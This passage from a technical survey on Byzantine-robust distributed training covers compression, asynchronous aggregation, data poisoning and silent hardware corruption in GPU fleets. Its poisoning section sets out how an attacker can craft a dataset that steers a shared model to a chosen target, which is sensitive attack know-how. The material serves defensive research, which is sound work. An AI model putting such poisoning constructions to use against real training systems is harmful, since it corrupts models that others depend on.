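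These errors add up until the next full-gradient round. The server calls such a round with probability p and can draw a larger group of workers for it. That round doesn't use clipping, so it still needs an honest majority. In all other rounds, the method works even if the server draws only one worker and that worker is Byzantine.

As with Byz-VR-MARINA, the guarantee is weak if full gradients are rare and workers hold different data. Allouah and colleagues point out that the floor is of order G²/p, which is 100 times G² at p = 0.01.

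### Reusing the last message from absent workers

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), the server stores the latest momentum from every worker. Each worker participates in a round with probability p and, if it does, updates its momentum. The server then applies its aggregation rule to all n stored vectors, old and new, so the Byzantine share is δ regardless of which workers participate.

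The price is that honest vectors now differ in age. The average age of a stored vector is (1 − p)/p rounds, which is one round at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.1. If the model moves a distance s per round, a gradient that is nine rounds old can be wrong by 9Ls. The proof controls this with small steps and a fixed limit on the length of every honest full gradient. It uses the two-parameter definition of robustness with constant c and gives a floor of order

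cδG²/p,

while the rest of the bound falls like 1/√(pT). There is no σ² in the floor, because the workers use momentum.

Otsuka and colleagues also state a lower bound of order δG²/p for every algorithm and conclude that the factor 1/p is unavoidable. This bound cannot hold for arbitrarily long training, because a server could keep the model fixed until it has called on every worker, and then take one step as if all had participated. Each step would take more rounds, but the floor would return to order δG². The factor 1/p is therefore better seen as a result of updating the model before every worker has reported.

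The tests used MNIST with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and p = 0.5. With these settings, about one round in 500 has at least as many Byzantine participants as honest ones. Robust rules applied only to the current participants diverged after about three passes over the data, with or without momentum. Delayed aggregation had the highest final accuracy under all six attacks. A momentum version of the clipping method stayed stable, but it came close to that accuracy only with a carefully chosen clipping radius. It also did worst of the four methods when there was no attack.

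### Why random sparsification confuses a robust rule

A worker can shorten its message by sending only k of the d coordinates of its gradient g, chosen at random and multiplied by d/k. The server fills in zeros for the rest. The result equals the gradient on average, with an expected squared error of (d/k − 1)‖g‖².

Suppose 25 honest workers all have the same gradient, whose 100 coordinates all equal 1. Each worker sends ten random coordinates, multiplied by 10 to keep the compressed gradient unbiased, and zeros for the other 90. In any given coordinate, about nine in ten workers send a zero, so the coordinate-wise median is almost always zero and the model doesn't move, even without an attack.

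Krum also fails. Compression raises the squared distance between two honest vectors from 0 to about 1,800. If a Byzantine worker sends the zero vector, its squared distance from each honest vector is only 1,000. Krum selects the zero vector because it is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other.

For honest workers with the same data, the variance is now (d/k − 1) times the squared gradient norm, as if their data satisfied the heterogeneity condition with B² = d/k − 1. The descent argument requires κB² < 1. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, κ is at least 1/3, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if d/k is below 4, meaning that workers send more than a quarter of their coordinates.

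In an early method from Data and Diggavi's *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020), workers send k random coordinates. Later methods either compress a quantity that shrinks during training or make all workers send the same coordinates.

### Error feedback

Sending the k largest coordinates, known as Top-k, usually works better in practice than sending random ones, but it is biased. If the gradient is (10, 1) in every round and k = 1, the server never receives the second coordinate.

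Error feedback corrects this. The worker and the server both keep a copy wᵢ of the worker's last known gradient. Each round, the worker sends C(∇fᵢ(x) − wᵢ), where C is the compressor, and both add this message to wᵢ. In the example, starting from wᵢ = 0, the worker sends (10, 0) and then (0, 1), which makes the copy exact.

The method needs a compressor that satisfies

‖C(v) − v‖² ≤ (1 − α)‖v‖²

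for some α between 0 and 1, at least on average. For Top-k, α = k/d. With a tenth of the coordinates per round and an unchanging gradient, the squared error falls by at least 10% in every round. As the model slows down, the copies approach the workers' true gradients, and their spread approaches the spread that comes from differences in data.

Byz-EF21, from *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023), applies a robust rule to these copies. For B = 0, its floor is of order (κ + √κ)G². When few workers are Byzantine, √κ is much larger than κ, and at κ = 0.01 this floor is 11 times κG². A variant also compresses the messages from the server to the workers, but its guaranteed number of rounds grows by another factor of 1/α for that direction.

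Byz-EF21 assumes full gradients. With minibatches, the difference ∇fᵢ(x) − wᵢ would never shrink, because each round adds new noise. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* proposes Byz-DM21, in which each worker compresses the difference between wᵢ and its twice-averaged momentum, which changes slowly. The floor for Byz-DM21 is of order κG², without the √κ. For small ε, the leading term in the number of rounds is of order ε⁻⁴ and does not depend on compression. A version with momentum-based variance reduction needs order ε⁻³ rounds.

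The bound in the paper's theorem does not prove linear speedup, because it contains a term of order σ/√T that remains even when κ is zero. The paper nevertheless remarks that the rate improves with the number of workers when none are Byzantine.

### Byz-DASHA-PAGE

Rammal and colleagues also improve on Byz-VR-MARINA, whose compressed version must occasionally send full vectors. They have each worker add its changes to its own previous vector instead of the server's last output, which Byzantine workers have already influenced. This lowers the error floor from order κG²/p to order κG², where p is the probability of a full-gradient round.

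Byz-DASHA-PAGE keeps this improvement and compresses every message. Each worker has its own low-noise gradient estimate uᵢ, which it updates with gradient differences and occasional full gradients. The server again holds a copy wᵢ. When the estimate changes from uᵢ to uᵢ′, the worker sends

C(uᵢ′ − uᵢ − a(wᵢ − uᵢ)),

where C is now an unbiased compressor, such as random sparsification, and a is between 0 and 1. On average, the message passes on the full change in uᵢ and removes a fraction a of the copy's old error. New compression noise is proportional to the length of what the worker compresses, so it disappears as the estimate settles and the old error fades.

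In tests with 16 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA under four attacks. When the workers had different data, it also ended with a smaller error. The model was a logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty, which is far simpler to train than a deep network.

### One mask for all workers

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell et al., 2025) addresses the cause of the problem more directly. In its method, RoSDHB, the server chooses k random coordinates per round and every worker sends those coordinates, so honest workers with equal gradients send equal messages. In the example with 100 coordinates, the median returns ten entries of 10, which is exactly the honest average.

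The server still receives no information about the other 90 coordinates in a single round. It therefore computes a momentum for each worker from that worker's compressed messages and aggregates the momenta. After many rounds, the momenta cover all coordinates.

The next table compares the four methods and omits constants from the floors. The last column assumes 11 million parameters, 32-bit numbers and k = d/10. An uncompressed vector would take 352 million bits.

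| Method | Gradients | Assumptions on honest losses | Floor | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Minibatch, sometimes full | (G, B) bound, limited differences in curvature | κG²/(1 − κB²) | 46 million |
| Byz-EF21 | Full | Same | (κ + √κ)G²/(1 − (κ + √κ)B²) | 46 million |
| Byz-DM21 | Minibatch | B = 0, each worker's loss smooth | κG² | 46 million |
| RoSDHB | Full | (G, B) bound, smooth average loss | κG²/(1 − κB²) | 35 million |

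RoSDHB uses a shared random seed to avoid sending the 11 million bits that identify which coordinates a worker has sent. The same method would work for Byz-DASHA-PAGE if each worker had its own seed, but not for Top-k, where the choice of coordinates depends on the gradient. RoSDHB also stores only two vectors on each worker, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE stores four.

A disadvantage of the shared mask is that all workers make the same compression error, so the errors don't partly cancel in the average as they do when workers choose coordinates independently. The part of RoSDHB's bound that vanishes with training is proportional to d/k, however many workers there are. For Byz-DASHA-PAGE with full gradients, the corresponding factor is about 1 + (d/k − 1)(1/√n + √κ), ignoring constants. At d/k = 10, the factor is about 8 for 25 workers with κ = 1/3, but 2.2 for 1,000 workers with κ = 0.01.

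The constants in RoSDHB's theorem are too large for the bound to explain the algorithm's performance. With L = Δ₀ = 1 and d/k = 10, the vanishing part of the bound falls below 1 only after about ten million rounds, while Gupta and colleagues trained for 250 to 300 rounds.

Those experiments used the trimmed mean with ten honest workers and one to nine Byzantine workers. Under inner-product manipulation, with workers sending at most a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy on MNIST and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. The CIFAR-10 runs used minibatches, which RoSDHB's theorem does not cover. Byz-DASHA-PAGE also needed more rounds on CIFAR-10 when workers sent more coordinates, contrary to its theory, so part of the gap may come from variance reduction working poorly on deep networks.

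### Stale gradients

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives. Fast workers don't wait for slow ones, but a slow worker's gradient is computed at parameters the server has since changed. If the server has taken 50 steps of length 0.01, that gradient can differ from the current one by up to 0.5L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. An honest but slow worker can therefore look like an outlier. The server also receives only one new vector at a time, so it has no group of new gradients to take a median of.

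In asynchronous training, the influence of Byzantine workers depends on how often they send gradients as well as on how many of them there are. Suppose two of ten workers are Byzantine and each sends ten gradients in the time an honest worker takes to send one. The Byzantine workers are a fifth of all workers but send 20 of every 28 gradients, or 71%. If the server takes a step for each gradient, most of its steps use Byzantine gradients, so the condition δ < 1/2 has to apply to the Byzantine share of updates rather than of workers.

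*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) proposed Kardam, one of the first defenses for asynchronous training. The server measures how much a worker's gradient has changed relative to how far the model has moved, and rejects the gradient if this ratio is high compared with other workers' ratios. A second filter stops a few workers from supplying most of the gradients in any run of consecutive updates. The ratio test alone can't detect a worker that always reverses its gradient or always adds the same bias, because that worker's ratio is exactly the same as an honest worker's.

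Zeno++, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, checks each gradient against one that the server computes on a small trusted dataset. It accepts the gradient if a step along it is expected to lower the loss on that data, or to raise it only slightly. Since each gradient is checked separately, the method doesn't need an honest majority. However, it needs trusted data that represents all honest workers, and a gradient with a small bias can still pass.

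### Buffers and weights

BASGD (Yang and Li, 2021) again gives the server several vectors to compare. The server assigns each worker to one of several buffers and averages the gradients that arrive in each buffer. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the buffer averages, updates the model and empties the buffers.

With five buffers of two workers each, the two Byzantine workers in the example can control at most two buffers, however fast they send, so the other three are still a majority. As in bucketing, a single Byzantine worker can spoil its whole group, so the server needs more than 2b buffers. The server waits longer with more buffers, and with one buffer per worker it has to wait for the slowest worker again.

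*Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) instead weights each worker by the number of updates it has sent. An average of many gradients is less noisy than an average of a few, so a rule that treats all workers equally wastes information. Suppose four honest workers have averages of 1.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3, based on 40, 30, 2 and 3 gradients, and a Byzantine worker with a weight of 25 has sent −10. The ordinary median of the five values is 0.4, which is based on only two gradients. The weighted median, which has at most half the total weight on either side, is 1.0.

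This works only if Byzantine workers hold less than half the total weight. In the earlier example they hold 71%, so they would control the weighted median. Giving each worker's latest vector equal weight would bring their share back to a fifth, but old and noisy vectors would then have as much influence as fresh ones.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, Dahan and Levy's optimal rate applies to smooth convex losses, workers with the same data distribution, and parameters confined to a bounded region. It therefore gives no guarantee for training a neural network. Delayed momentum aggregation covers nonconvex losses and old vectors, but its proof assumes that workers participate at random, while in an asynchronous system a Byzantine worker can choose when to send.

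## Byzantine workers and corrupted training examples

The guarantees so far hold only when the number of bad workers is limited. Bad data, such as mislabeled images or fake product reviews, is often a more likely problem. In that case, the workers run the correct program on corrupted examples. Whether a robust aggregation rule helps depends on how these examples are spread over the workers and how large a gradient a single example can produce.

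### Three adversaries

| | Byzantine worker | Poisoned worker | Altered examples in a shared dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Every vector the worker sends | All examples on that worker | A fraction of all examples |
| Acts | In every round | Usually before training | Before training |
| Can see | The server's rule and all honest vectors | The honest workers' data distributions | At most the rest of the dataset |
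| Workers affected | The same b workers | The same b workers | Different workers in each round |

A poisoned worker follows the protocol and computes correct gradients on bad data. A Byzantine worker can do the same, so a guarantee against b Byzantine workers also covers b poisoned ones. The guarantee does not cover altered examples spread over all workers, because then no worker is entirely honest. A worker with clean data and a faulty chip counts as Byzantine rather than poisoned, because its output may not be the gradient of any example.

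### A corrupted example still produces a gradient

How much the protocol restricts a poisoned worker depends on the loss. Softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, has one block of gradient coordinates per class. For an example with input vector a, the block of class k is (pₖ − 1)a if k is the label and pₖa otherwise, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Changing the label therefore moves the example's gradient by exactly √2‖a‖, whatever the current model, and an attacker who can change only labels can't move it further.

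Under squared error, an attacker who freely chooses inputs can produce a gradient of any size. For an input q and a target y, the loss (qᵀx − y)²/2 has the gradient (qᵀx − y)q. To produce the gradient g at the current parameters x, the attacker can set q = g and y = gᵀx − 1.

A corrupted training example still commits the attacker to one loss function. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, currently at 0, and the attacker wants a gradient of 1,000. The example q = 1,000 and y = −1 produces that gradient, but its gradient is zero at x = −0.001, and beyond that point it pushes the parameter back. A Byzantine worker could send 1,000 in every round, regardless of the parameter's value.

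If the gradient norm of any single example is at most C, a poisoned worker's vector has length at most C, even if all its examples are bad. A Byzantine worker can send a vector of length 10⁹, which no number of bad examples on one worker can match when C is smaller than that.

### How many batches contain a bad example

Suppose 25 workers draw minibatches from a large shuffled dataset in which 1% of the examples are corrupt. A minibatch of m examples contains at least one corrupt example with probability 1 − 0.99ᵐ.

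| Examples per batch | Batches with a corrupt example | Average number of the 25 workers affected | Average corrupt share of an affected batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 6.9 | 3.6% |
| 69 | 50% | 12.5 | 2.0% |
| 256 | 92% | 23 | 1.1% |

If every worker with a corrupt example counted as Byzantine, there would be no honest majority in about 0.8% of rounds with batches of 32, and in nearly every round with batches of 256. The theory would then give no guarantee, even though a batch of 256 has only two or three corrupt examples on average.

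It makes more sense to treat all 25 workers as honest but training on a slightly wrong loss. Each worker's expected gradient is 0.99 times the clean-data gradient plus 0.01 times the corrupt-data gradient. Where this mixture is zero, the clean gradient is 1/99 as long as the corrupt one, so its norm is at most C/99. Ordinary averaging therefore does little harm to the average clean loss if C is moderate. Like any bound on the average gradient, this one could still miss a targeted change to a few inputs.

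Robust aggregation can't reliably remove this remaining error, because all workers share it. Worker momentum makes the workers' vectors even more alike. With β = 0.9 and batches of 32, a worker's momentum covers about 320 recent examples, and the chance that none of them is corrupt is only 4%. With one example per batch and no momentum, the median would filter out most corrupt examples, since only one vector in 100 is corrupt. But gradient noise is then at its highest, and the median may also filter out rare honest examples.

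### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

Some results suggest that poisoned data can be as harmful as arbitrary gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for personalized learning, where each user i has a local model yᵢ and all users share a global model x. Training minimizes the sum of the local losses plus a penalty for each user, such as λ‖x − yᵢ‖², that keeps yᵢ close to x. Each user sends the server the gradient of its own penalty with respect to x.

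Suppose an attacker can send arbitrary vectors that steer x to a target x*, and that these vectors settle at a limit g. The attacker can get almost the same result with data alone:

1. It calculates the local model y = x* − g/(2λ). The penalty's gradient at x* is then 2λ(x* − y) = g, exactly the vector the attack needs.
2. It creates many examples and labels them with the model y.
3. It follows the protocol. With enough examples, local training finds a model close to y, and x ends up close to x*.

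The theorem requires convex local losses, a constant step size and an attack whose vectors converge. It also requires that a user who supplies enough consistent data gets a local model close to the one that generated the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this property for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack it, partly because swapping neurons can change the parameters without changing the function. The theory can still apply to the last layer if the other layers are fixed, but the attacker must then be able to construct inputs with chosen internal representations.

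In a test on MNIST, the attacker was one of 11 users and wanted the global model to label every digit as the next one. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 crafted images against 60,000 honest ones. The crafted images had pixel values outside the normal range, and a version with valid pixels needed considerably more images. For linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input grows in proportion to the number of users and its target in proportion to the square of that number. A simple outlier check could catch such an example, but the attacker could avoid detection by spreading the effect over many examples of ordinary size.

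When the penalty is λ‖x − yᵢ‖ instead of the squared distance, no user's gradient can be longer than λ, and the direct gradient attack failed on MNIST. The theorem still holds for this penalty, because it limits data and gradients equally. The equivalence therefore means that forcing users to send genuine gradients gives little protection in this setting, but it does not imply that a poisoned user can always steer the model.

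### The same order of training error

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) asked whether protecting against Byzantine workers is excessive if the real threat is poisoned data. They studied the standard setting with one shared model, for smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. They assumed that the honest workers' data differ by at most G, with B = 0.

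With b poisoned workers, no first-order method can guarantee an excess loss below order δG²/μ. The proof resembles the earlier one in which eight workers send x and two send x − a. Since x − a is the gradient of the loss x²/2 − ax, poisoned workers that follow the protocol can carry out the same attack that proves the lower bound for Byzantine workers.

A method designed for Byzantine workers reaches the same order. Using worker momentum, the trimmed mean and decreasing step sizes, Farhadkhani and colleagues get within ε of a floor of order δG²/μ after a number of rounds of order

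((1 + b)/n) · Lσ²/(μ²ε) + (L/μ)·log(Δ₀/ε).

The lower bound on the number of rounds under poisoning is the same but without a factor of L/μ in the first term. The results match when L/μ and n/(n − 2b) are both bounded by constants.

However, the constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart. For 17 workers, 4 of them bad, the lower bound proved under poisoning is 0.077G²/μ, while the guarantee for the trimmed mean allows 17G²/μ, about 225 times as much. A method that exploited the limits on poisoned gradients could therefore still do much better in practice without contradicting the theorem.

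The same paper covers altered examples spread over all workers. Suppose that, in addition to the b poisoned workers, up to q of the N examples on every other worker are corrupt. The best possible excess loss is then of order

δG²/μ + (q/N)σ²/μ,

where σ² is now the variance of a single clean example's gradient on its worker. To reach it, each worker computes the gradients of all its examples separately and takes their trimmed mean, with q in place of b. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the workers' results. With 1% corrupt examples, the second term is of order 0.01σ²/μ, however many batches would contain one.

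This requires a pass over all the data in every round. A worker that used minibatches would have to allow for random variation in the number of corrupt examples per batch. Batches of 256 contain 2.56 corrupt examples on average, but the worker would have to drop eight values at each end to cover about 99.9% of batches.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that fully poisoned workers are the stronger threat when workers hold different data, because the term for scattered corrupted examples does not contain G. This holds only if G² is larger than σ². If the data are well shuffled, G is close to zero and most of the variation between examples is in σ². Scattered corruption then leaves a larger error floor than the same number of bad examples concentrated on a few workers, whose updates the server can outvote.

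### Plain averaging under false labels

If the attacker can change only labels, a robust aggregation rule may do more harm than the attack. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) compares the mean with robust aggregators for smooth nonconvex losses and full gradients. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and ∇f, the average of the honest workers' gradients, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and ∇f.

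The honest gradients average to ∇f, so the error of the plain average comes only from the poisoned workers. They make up a fraction δ of all workers, and each one's gradient deviates from ∇f by at most A, so the error is at most δA. By the descent argument, the squared gradient norm has a floor of order δ²A². A robust rule has an error of at most ρξ, which gives a floor of order ρ²ξ². Peng and colleagues show that ρ can't be below δ/(1 − 2δ) when fewer than a third of the workers are poisoned.

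Comparing these bounds, plain averaging has the better guarantee whenever

A < ξ/(1 − 2δ).

A can be up to 1.25 times ξ when one of ten workers is poisoned, and up to 1.89 times ξ when four of 17 are. As δ approaches one half, the trimmed mean's bound goes to infinity, while the plain average's bound stays finite. Even a finite bound may not be useful, because δ²A² may exceed the squared gradient at the start of training.

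For softmax regression with nonnegative inputs, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most 2√K times the largest norm of any worker's average input, where K is the number of classes. When honest workers hold data from very different classes, ξ can be almost as large. An honest worker with images of only one digit then deviates from the average about as much as a worker with false labels, so a rule that suppresses outliers discards useful data.

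This is consistent with the lower bound of order δG², even though δ² is smaller than δ, because ξ is the largest deviation and G² is an average of squared deviations. In the ten-worker example, A = a, so δ²A² = 0.04a². This equals G²/4, the error found earlier for plain averaging, and is above the unavoidable G²/16.

Peng and colleagues compared plain averaging with the trimmed mean, centered clipping and two other defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one poisoned worker out of ten. One attack replaced each of that worker's labels k with 9 − k. The other replaced each label with the one least likely under the current model. This second attack adapts during training, so it falls outside the usual definition of data poisoning.

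- With randomly divided data, almost all methods came close to the accuracy without an attack.
- With moderately different data, the best method varied. On softmax regression, the two other defenses did better than plain averaging.
- With one class per worker, plain averaging was best in every test, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

In the last setting, even plain averaging did not reach the accuracy achieved without an attack. Only the poisoned worker had images of its class, so no defense could have learned that class from the honest workers. The measured values of ξ and A were also close in this setting, as the theory predicts. In another test, which varied the proportion of false labels, plain averaging improved relative to the robust rules as the workers' data differed more or the attack weakened.

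In a longer version of the paper, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to minibatches and worker momentum. They note that the optimality results for robust rules allow bad workers to cause unlimited disturbance, whereas the disturbance from label poisoning is limited. This explains why robust rules can be optimal in Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) and still perform worse than averaging here. If even one worker might be Byzantine, A has no limit and the argument for plain averaging no longer holds.

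### A larger difference on new data

These results concern the training loss. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) study the difference between the training loss and the loss on new data. They use uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any test example can change when one honest training example is replaced. The expected difference is at most this amount.

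The aggregation rule in most of their analysis, called SMEA, looks at every group of n − b vectors, picks the group whose variance in its most variable direction is smallest, and returns the group's average. For convex, L-smooth losses, γ ≤ 1/L and N examples per worker, they prove that the stability after T rounds is at most

- 2γC²T(b/h + 1/(hN)) with b poisoned workers,
- 2γC²T(√κ + 1/(hN)) with b Byzantine workers.

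Here κ uses the same largest directional variance in place of the total variance. The term 1/(hN) is the usual effect of replacing one of the hN examples. For poisoned workers, the other term arises because the replacement can change which workers the rule selects. At most b of the h selected workers change, and no gradient has norm greater than C, so this changed selection makes the two updates differ by at most 2γCb/h per round.

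Byzantine workers can do more damage than corrupted training examples because they can react to the replacement. Suppose the loss is zx, where x is the parameter and z is a training example between −C and C. Of 15 workers, five honest ones hold z = C, five honest ones hold z = −C, and five are Byzantine.

1. The Byzantine workers send 2C in every round. The ten vectors with the smallest variance are theirs and the five honest ones equal to C. Their average is 1.5C, so x reaches −1.5γCT after T rounds.
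2. Now one honest example changes from C to 0. The Byzantine workers notice the difference and send an enormous number instead. The rule discards them and averages the honest vectors, so x stays close to zero.

One example changed the result by about 1.5γCT. Poisoned workers could not do this, because they must choose their data before training and no example here has a gradient of 2C.

Boudou and colleagues prove that the Byzantine term can be as large as order √(b/(n − 2b)) when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine. The table gives both terms for 15 workers, without constants.

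| Bad workers | Poisoned, b/h | Byzantine, √(b/(n − 2b)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

For a large system just short of a Byzantine majority, the ratio exceeds √n/2. In a special case with one example per worker, the same ratio applies to the difference between training loss and loss on new data. That difference is only 1/(4h) of the stability value, so it can be small even when the ratio is large. In a simulation of the construction with 15 workers, Byzantine workers caused a larger error than corrupted examples at every b from 1 to 7. It remains open whether Byzantine workers are worse by more than a constant factor when they make up less than a third of the system. The separation theorem covers only convex losses, but the paper also has stability results for smooth nonconvex losses.

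The 2024 study by Farhadkhani and colleagues found the same order of error for Byzantine workers and corrupted training examples because its proof compares the server's update with the honest gradient in each round. This comparison does not use the fact that a poisoned worker still sends a gradient. The study's honest workers also draw new examples in every round, so the result does not depend on a fixed training set. A stability analysis compares two whole training runs, and in that comparison it matters that poisoned workers commit to their data.

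The equivalence theorem from 2022 is also compatible with the stability gap. In the theorem, the honest users' data are fixed and the attacker constructs a dataset tailored to them. The stability analysis instead changes one honest example while keeping the poisoned data the same. Boudou and colleagues say the equivalence applies only to non-robust training, which is slightly overstated because it also covers the penalty that limits each user's gradient to length λ.

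Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to hold each worker to a dataset fixed in advance. The worker would prove that its updates come from that dataset and that the data values are in an allowed range, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then do no more harm than a worker with poisoned data, but the server would still need a defense against bad data.

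## Silent data corruption in accelerator fleets

A worker with clean data and a correct program can still send a wrong gradient if its chip miscalculates. Engineers call this *silent data corruption* when the hardware reports no error and the program continues with the wrong result. Large training runs use thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators for months, so even very rare faults occur. Under the standard fault model, a broken chip is a Byzantine worker, but it behaves quite differently from an attacker.

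### How a chip returns a wrong number without an alarm

Data-center memory usually has an error-correcting code (ECC), which can reveal that a stored value has changed but not that it was wrong from the start. The hardware stores a few check bits with each value and, on reading, tests whether the value still matches them. The most common codes correct one flipped bit and detect two, but can miss three or more. If a defective multiplier returns 13 for 3 × 4, the hardware computes check bits for 13 and stores both. When the program reads the value back, the check bits match because the memory still holds what the chip wrote. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that ECC also misses errors on unprotected communication paths.

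Factory tests miss many defects because a faulty circuit may fail only under certain conditions. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Some miscalculated only in one number format, or only for inputs in a certain range. The GPUs' temperatures and clock frequencies looked normal, and their ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance.

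A faulty chip may get the same computation wrong only occasionally. In a second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The wrong results were a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, and infinity. On another GPU, they traced the errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, whose other circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. They also found one memory fault in which a single bit flipped and ECC did not respond. Zheng and colleagues traced none of their cases to memory.

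### How often it happens

The first reports from large fleets were about CPUs. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few unreliable cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Silent data corruptions at scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described the same problem at Meta and attributed it to timing errors, manufacturing variation and wear. For newer accelerators, ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a vendor's collection of case summaries, attributes to Meta a figure of about one fault per thousand devices. These figures don't directly give the error rate of a training run, which also depends on how often a faulty device errs.

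*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) quotes rates for two large runs, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3. The table compares them with the count from Lei and colleagues, converted where possible to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

| Run | What the figure counts | Rate per 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2023) | Google's estimate of one event every one to two weeks | unknown |
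| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 6 interruptions in 54 days | one every 14 days |
| ByteDance, 35 million GPU-hours | 18 confirmed incidents on 13 GPUs | one every 8 days |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 of the 18 incidents | one every 49 days |

Meta's figure counts only faults that interrupted the job, so the last row is the closer comparison. By that measure, the ByteDance runs had fewer failures, but the fleets used different hardware and tests. Screening also changes the rate within a fleet. ByteDance's engineers removed faulty GPUs as they found them, and 13 of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the period.

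Some hardware faults look like software bugs. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which a GPU corrupted the table that assigned data to parts of the model, and the program later crashed with an error message about mismatched array sizes. Engineers may spend days searching correct code before they suspect the hardware.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Each pair ran the same training program with every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between the two machines had to come from the hardware. To keep errors from accumulating, the researchers overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's, after every block within a layer in one experiment and after every training step in another.

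Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in the first experiment. On the worst one, about 3% of the values output by the attention blocks were wrong, but on most of the others, fewer than one in 100,000 were. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the largest error in a whole gradient was only 5.1% of the gradient's length. By the descent argument, an error this small can't stop the loss from falling under plain gradient descent if the minibatch gradient is close to the full gradient.

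In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while they trained a model from scratch. The faulty machines' loss curves were almost identical to the healthy machine's, but their weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no error until step 450, after which its model drifted about as fast as the others. The researchers conclude that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss determines how quickly the paths separate.

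Silent data corruption can change a trained model without making it less accurate. In one study on real faulty hardware, a language model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on question-answering tasks, and most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the healthy machine had seen the data in another order. But on one task the loss spiked on several machines. Most of them recovered, though on one the spike came near the end of the run and left a model with 0% accuracy, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, another such study, also found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

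These experiments trained each model entirely on one faulty machine. In a large run, averaging over 20 copies of the model would shrink a 5.1% error in one copy's gradient to about 0.3%. But averaging would not protect against a gradient that is wrong by a factor of a billion.

### Which bits do the damage

Faulty machines produce errors at unpredictable times and places, so Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults on a healthy GPU. They trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions. The inputs were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits.

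Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping certain middle exponent bits raised it, and flipping any of the three highest exponent bits led to NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation. These differences follow from the floating-point format. A flipped fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size. An exponent bit that flips from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 or more, depending on its position, so a gradient value of 0.000001 can become 0.066. A flip from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor, which does much less harm because at worst the value drops out of the sum.

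The effect of a fault also depended on whether it occurred in the forward pass, which computes the loss, or the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Faults in the forward pass caused at most brief spikes in the loss, although they did change the weights. Almost all the measurable increases in final loss came from faults in the backward pass, where the gradient norm jumped from about 2 to between 10² and 10¹⁹, and occasionally to infinity.

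Gradient clipping prevented most of this damage. But clipping shortens a gradient by multiplying it by the length limit divided by the gradient's norm, so if the norm is infinite, the factor is zero. The optimizer then discards the gradient and moves on old momentum alone. In a run with thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could waste the other GPUs' computation for that step. Without clipping, training stopped completely once Adam's running average of squared gradients became infinite, because Adam divides each update by the square root of that average.

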